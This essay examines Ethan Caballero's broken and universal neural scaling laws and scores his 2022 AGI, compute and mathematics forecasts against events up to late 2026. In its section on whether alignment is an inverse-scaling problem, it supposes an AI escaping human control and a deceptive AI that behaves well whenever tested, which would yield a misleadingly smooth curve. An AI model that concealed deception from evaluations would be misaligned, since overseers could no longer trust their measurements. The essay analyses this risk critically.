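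There is little outside evidence so far. *RoboJEPA* also tested UNSL, which did worse than a plain power law in the simulated kitchens (5.7 against 3.7), but compute was the only input, so the test did not cover what the formula was designed for. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposed a simpler formula with separate terms for a model that is too small, trained too briefly, or overfitted. It had the lowest error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests against five rivals, which included BNSL with two breaks but not UNSL.

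To find out how early UNSL can detect a change, Caballero and colleagues used a task called sparse parity. The network receives a string of 40 bits and must determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even. It must learn which four from 91,390 possibilities. The task is well known because training shows no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. They averaged more than 100 runs per point and extrapolated the results accurately, in one case to scales ten times larger in more than one of the formula's inputs at once.

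They then repeated the noiseless simulation and found much the same limit as before. The formula can extrapolate past a break only if the fitted points come close enough to it. They give no general figure for how close is close enough.

Having several inputs gives an experimenter more ways to get close to a break. If a break occurs wherever N²·T reaches 10^18, a model with 1 million parameters gets there after 1 million steps, while one with 10 million parameters gets there after 10,000 steps and uses a tenth of the compute. An experimenter who varies both inputs can look for the point where seeing the break takes the least compute, but someone still has to train a model that nearly reaches it.

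### Is alignment an inverse scaling problem?

That condition matters greatly for Caballero's claim that all alignment problems are inverse scaling problems, especially his suggestion that interpretability and controllability might improve for a long time and then decline. He told The Inside View that models currently become more interpretable as they grow, citing the image model CLIP, but that people might one day be as unable to understand models' concepts as dogs are to understand calculus.

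The claim is hard to test as he states it, because a measure that has only ever improved might still get worse in the future. Such a reversal is possible. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that researchers have found language tasks on which performance declines as models grow, and others on which it declines and then recovers. But recovery is the opposite of the pattern he fears, and a reversal on a language task is little evidence of whether people will lose control of a system. The benchmark tasks for UNSL don't test for loss of control either, since they measure image recognition, next-word prediction and common sense.

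BNSL can represent a curve that improves and then worsens, and one finding in the UNSL paper gives some reason to hope that such a turn would be visible in advance. Caballero and colleagues report that in their experiments these turns always seem to be the sum of two power laws, one falling and one rising. Suppose error is x^(-0.5) + 0.0001·x^0.5, which is lowest at x = 10,000. At x = 1,000 the rising part is already a tenth as large as the falling part, so careful measurements could detect it. If the rising part grew as x^5 instead, with the same turning point, it would be less than a millionth as large as the falling part at x = 1,000, and measurements would probably miss it. The evidence for this pattern comes from overfitting and from settings such as the learning rate, and interpretability or controllability may behave differently.

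If the break is sharp, forecasters need results from systems close to it. For controllability, that means systems close to escaping human control. Trazzi later asked Caballero whether running such experiments might produce a deceptive AI. Caballero thought it plausible, but said that the change doesn't become dramatic until after the break, and that forecasters with enough runs don't need data from the steepest part. The noiseless simulation supports his claim about data, but in the real experiment, the addition forecasts still needed data from well past the break, even with more than 1,000 runs per point.

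All of this assumes that there is something to plot, and Caballero concedes that for deception there may not be. Worse, a deceptive system that behaved well whenever it was tested would produce a smoothly improving curve, and any formula fitted to it would predict further improvement. He mentioned one proposed remedy, looking inside the model for the "deception circuits", but that would depend on interpretability, one of the two measures he expects to decline in the most capable systems.

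## Caballero's forecasts compared with what happened

In his papers, Caballero predicts the next points on a curve. In interviews he has also predicted events, such as when AGI will arrive and who will build it. This section counts a statement as a forecast if Caballero made it himself, on a known date, in terms that events could contradict. That excludes jokes and rumors. It also excludes other people's plans, such as one he described to The Inside View. He said that in 2019 Greg Brockman of OpenAI had announced a plan to train a model with 100 trillion parameters by 2024, and that the plan might have changed since Chinchilla.

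### Jokes and complaints

Caballero's jokes are harder to tell from his forecasts than most researchers' are. In late 2022 he wrote on Twitter that the family office of Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher who died in 2017, was offering $1 billion to anyone who could "break" BNSL. In the comments on *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, one reader took this and similar claims as signs of a crackpot. Krueger replied that Caballero has "an unusual communication style" but that the work is legitimate. Rish wrote that the paper was entirely serious, and joked that she had promised to double the prize. Both supervise Caballero and co-wrote the paper, so they were also defending their own work.

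A former moderator of the chat server run by EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, wrote that Caballero had a "long-standing habit" of making misleading, sensationalized or false statements there about scaling and other subjects. Moderators at first ignored the posts or argued with him, and later deleted some and suspended him temporarily. The former moderator had been away for some months and did not know whether this had continued.

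Caballero posted an annotated graph from Kaplan's paper with the comment that it was "apparently wrong now" because of Chinchilla. That was a fair reading of Chinchilla. According to the annotation, the point where data replaces compute as the bottleneck also predicts AGI. This doesn't follow from either paper, because the two curves that cross at that point describe next-word prediction and can't be used to date when machines will outperform people at most work.

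The supervisors vouched for a paper and the moderator described chat messages, so both accounts can be true. The moderator's complaint is a good reason to disregard Caballero's unsourced remarks, but it matters much less for forecasts that anyone can check.

### The forecasts

Nearly all the dated forecasts come from the spring 2022 interview. The 2023 conference slides contain one more but give no date for AGI. Caballero may have posted others on X between 2023 and 2026, so the verdicts below cover a few early statements and are not a full track record.

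| Date | Forecast | Situation in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | AGI: "2040 is my median", 10% by about 2035 | No AGI; many forecasters now expect it sooner | Open |
| Spring 2022 | AGI "may be 10 years, but not five years" away | No AGI; the five years end in spring 2027 | Open, probably right |
| Spring 2022 | Video and hardware will hold AGI back | Text and code have driven rapid progress | Open |
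| Spring 2022 | Text and code will run short "earlier than we thought" | Developers have found more text than his highest estimate | Estimates wrong, shortage open |
| Spring 2022 | Whoever has the best way to fund supercomputers "wins" | The leading developers all have enormous funding | Too vague |
| Spring 2022 | China may move first, with a $40 billion training run | No such run; China is well behind in compute | Open, looks unlikely |
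| Spring 2022 | Mathematics is "easier than I had thought" | AI solves famous open problems | Right |
| Spring 2022 | GPT-4 will not be capable enough to wreck the world | OpenAI released it in 2023 and the world survived | Right |
| November 2022 | The order of self-improvement and a first failed deception | Accounts of what he said conflict | Too vague |
| 2023 | Compute will probably be the bottleneck for capabilities | Developers need more compute, but also better data and methods | Too vague |

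The November 2022 entry comes from Caballero's second interview with Trazzi. They discussed the order in which software gains, hardware gains, self-improvement and a first failed attempt at deception would come. Published summaries of the conversation contradict each other on whether he expected self-improvement or the failed deception first.

### When AGI will arrive

Trazzi asked Caballero for the dates by which he was 10% and 90% confident AGI would arrive. Caballero gave only the 10% date, about 2035, and said the timing depended mostly on compute. Since his median was 2040, he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the 13 years before 2035, which averages less than 1% per year, and a 40% chance of arriving in the next five, which averages 8% per year. The jump makes sense if he expected computers to become powerful enough at about that time.

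Many forecasters now expect AGI much earlier than Caballero did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Caballero gave AGI a 10% chance by a date seven years later. His definition covers physical work, since he agreed with Trazzi that a system that could talk perfectly but not control a robot would not be AGI. That explains some of the gap between the forecasts, but probably not most of it.

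In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil still gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Caballero's date is now on the cautious side, but informed people still defend it. If AGI arrived in 2028, the 10% figure would make his forecast look bad, though a median of 2040 alone would be compatible with a wide range of earlier dates.

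Caballero's claim that AGI was more than five years away will probably turn out to be right, since the five years end in a few months, although his reasons for it have held up less well.

### Text, video and hardware

Caballero ruled out AGI within five years because he thought that it would need both text and video, and that video scaled much worse than text. YouTube was the largest and most varied source of video. He guessed that a model would learn from it by contrastive training, which gives frames close together in time similar internal representations. Developers could then quickly adapt those representations to other tasks, such as controlling a robot. He did not expect hardware to improve fast enough for models to get far along the YouTube scaling curve in five years.

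Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, the 10^15-parameter model that Caballero had in mind would need roughly 2×10^16 tokens and 1.2×10^32 operations, about 200 million times Chinchilla's compute. The right ratio for video could be quite different, but not by enough to make such a model feasible by 2027.

He also mentioned an estimate by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra that training compute might level off at 10^12 times its 2020 amount, perhaps around 2070. Caballero objected that this counted every available chip, whereas training a very large model depends on the speed of the fastest supercomputer. This would make the largest feasible model smaller than Cotra's total suggests. The speed of one supercomputer isn't an absolute limit, though, because Google had already split the training of PaLM, its 2022 language model, across two, as Caballero noted in the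 same interview.

Trazzi suggested a faster route, in which AI that is good at coding makes engineers more productive, which then speeds up everything else. Caballero accepted that such tools might help people design better chips, and pointed out that Nvidia was already using AI for this, but he would only go as far as "may be 10 years". So far, events have been closer to Trazzi's route. The AI Futures Project's main evidence for its early dates is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That research has gone ahead without a giant model trained on YouTube. Video and hardware could still hold back robots, so the forecast remains open.

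Caballero's estimates of how much text was available came from Kaplan. The low one was 500 billion tokens for the best-equipped organization, and the high one was 10 trillion, mostly in English. The low estimate was already wrong when he was interviewed, because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta exceeded the high estimate two years later, announcing in April 2024 that it had trained Llama 3, an openly available language model, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

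His reasoning was better than his numbers. Developers who followed Chinchilla instead of Kaplan would run out of text sooner. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 500 billion parameters, half the size of the trillion-parameter models he talked about. But a shortage of text matters less than he expected if models can improve in other ways. He thought code in particular would run short, yet coding has become one of the things AI does best.

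In the 2023 slides, Caballero and colleagues said the bottleneck for capabilities "at any point in the AGI timeline" is probably compute, and the bottleneck for alignment is probably data or measurement. They did not explain how to tell which bottleneck matters more when a developer is short of both compute and data.

### Money, supercomputers and China

Caballero predicted that the best-funded supercomputer would win, but only if its owner had the nerve to use it for one enormous training run. Kaplan had told him that Google and Amazon had at least ten times as much compute as OpenAI or Anthropic, but divided it among many teams.

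The current leaders loosely fit the claim. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, and Google's third, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). None of these companies is short of money. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares that month in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

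But good models also attract money, so the ranking can't show which came first. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data center and does not have a model in the top three. This is only weak evidence against Caballero, because one site is not a company's total compute and the owner can rent it out. To make the claim testable, he would have had to say whether he meant money, total compute or the largest single machine.

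Caballero was wrong to call OpenAI "a small actor in this now". His reason was that former Google employees had founded three startups, Adept, Character and Inflection, and raised more than $60 million for each. OpenAI is still one of the two leading developers, and none of the three startups is among the leaders.

For China, Caballero guessed that the Beijing Academy of AI, which brings together government, industry and universities, would announce that it had spent about $40 billion training a 10^15-parameter model on all of YouTube. Kaplan would then take his straight-line scaling plots to the White House and urge the United States to do the same. Caballero thought that only fear of losing its place as a superpower would make a country spend so much.

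So far the money has come mainly from companies and their investors. Anthropic's share sale alone was worth twice the cost of the Chinese training run Caballero imagined. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's. Caballero gave no date, so his forecast could still come true, but China would first have to close a large gap in chips.

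### Mathematics

Caballero's best forecast was about mathematics, though he phrased it as a change of mind. He was most impressed by a day in early 2022 when DeepMind presented AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, and OpenAI presented a system that proved some olympiad problems. He said the problems weren't especially hard, but the proofs surprised him because slides by Dan Hendrycks had shown mathematics scaling worse than other subjects. Trazzi thought OpenAI's method would not scale well, because a proof can continue in infinitely many ways at each step. Caballero replied that he now thought mathematics was easier than he had believed, though not easy.

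Later results went well beyond that. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

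In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated the trend in accuracy on a set of competition problems and concluded that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to solve 40% of them. In 2022 Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 50%. The forecast was too high by more than 23 orders of magnitude because Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed that developers would change only model size.

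### What the progress came from

Minerva also helps separate the sources of progress, because Google made it from an existing model, PaLM. The largest PaLM solved 8.8% of the problems. After further training on mathematical and scientific text, the same model solved 33.6% on its first attempt. When it attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer, it solved 50.3%. The number of parameters stayed the same. Most of the gain came from more suitable data, and most of the rest from inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering.

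This counts against the strict reading of "scale is all you need", but not against scale in general, because smaller versions of Minerva did worse and both the extra training and the repeated attempts used more compute. The example is from 2022, and developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

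By late 2024 skeptics were arguing that "model scaling", the older kind, was dead, since no laboratory had produced a convincing leap in the almost two years since GPT-4, and that inference scaling would take its place. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl examined this view in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which Simon Willison (2024) summarized under the same title. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued earlier that year that scaling alone would almost certainly not lead to AGI. They pointed to signs that good training text was running out and to commercial pressure for smaller models, which cost less to run.

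AI has kept improving in mathematics and coding, so the missing leap did not mean that progress was ending. The narrower point about model size has held up better. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, expressed a similar view. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that an age of research would follow. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to help, but not to transform AI.

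The contribution of each source since 2024 is hard to determine. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use longer chains of reasoning well, so part of its benefit appears only when the model is allowed to think for longer. Inference compute can also produce better training data, because a developer can let a model think at length, keep the correct answers and train the next model on them. Separating the effects would require changing one source while holding the others fixed, but released models usually differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning and answer length all at once.

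The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different doubt in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, which is that the scaling curves are very shallow. In Kaplan's fit, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but Ord points out that further improvement still requires exponentially more compute. Computer scientists don't consider it great progress to repeatedly speed up an exponential algorithm by a constant factor.

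Ord is right about the shape of the curve, but gains can still be steady if the compute needed for a given quality keeps falling. Suppose each step up in quality takes ten times as much compute, and better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year. That saving is worth about half a step per year, so after ten years the same computer can reach nearly five steps higher. Over the four years from 2022 to 2026, such savings would be worth about 81 times as much compute with no new hardware, a large contribution that the strict reading leaves out.

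Samuel Albanie, a machine-learning researcher, argues the other side in an essay quoted in New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026). He describes colleagues who were openly skeptical in 2023 and 2024 but quietly started using these systems in 2025. In his view, people accept the importance of compute only after the results of scaling have shocked them in a field they know well. His colleagues' adoption of the systems is good evidence that they became useful, but weaker evidence of why, since engineers who try a new model can't tell whether it improved through size, better data or longer reasoning.

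In 2022, Caballero did not anticipate how early developers would use reinforcement learning to make models more capable. Trazzi suggested that programmers' reactions to Copilot, a coding assistant, would provide free data for improving models. Caballero said he saw such feedback as mainly useful for alignment, through reinforcement learning from human preferences, and that nobody had worked out how to use people to improve pretraining. Since then, reinforcement learning has become one of the main ways developers make models more capable. His plan did include something similar, because hundreds of models competing in a simulation would have learned by trial and error. But he placed that stage after the 10^15-parameter model, while developers started much earlier, with far smaller models.
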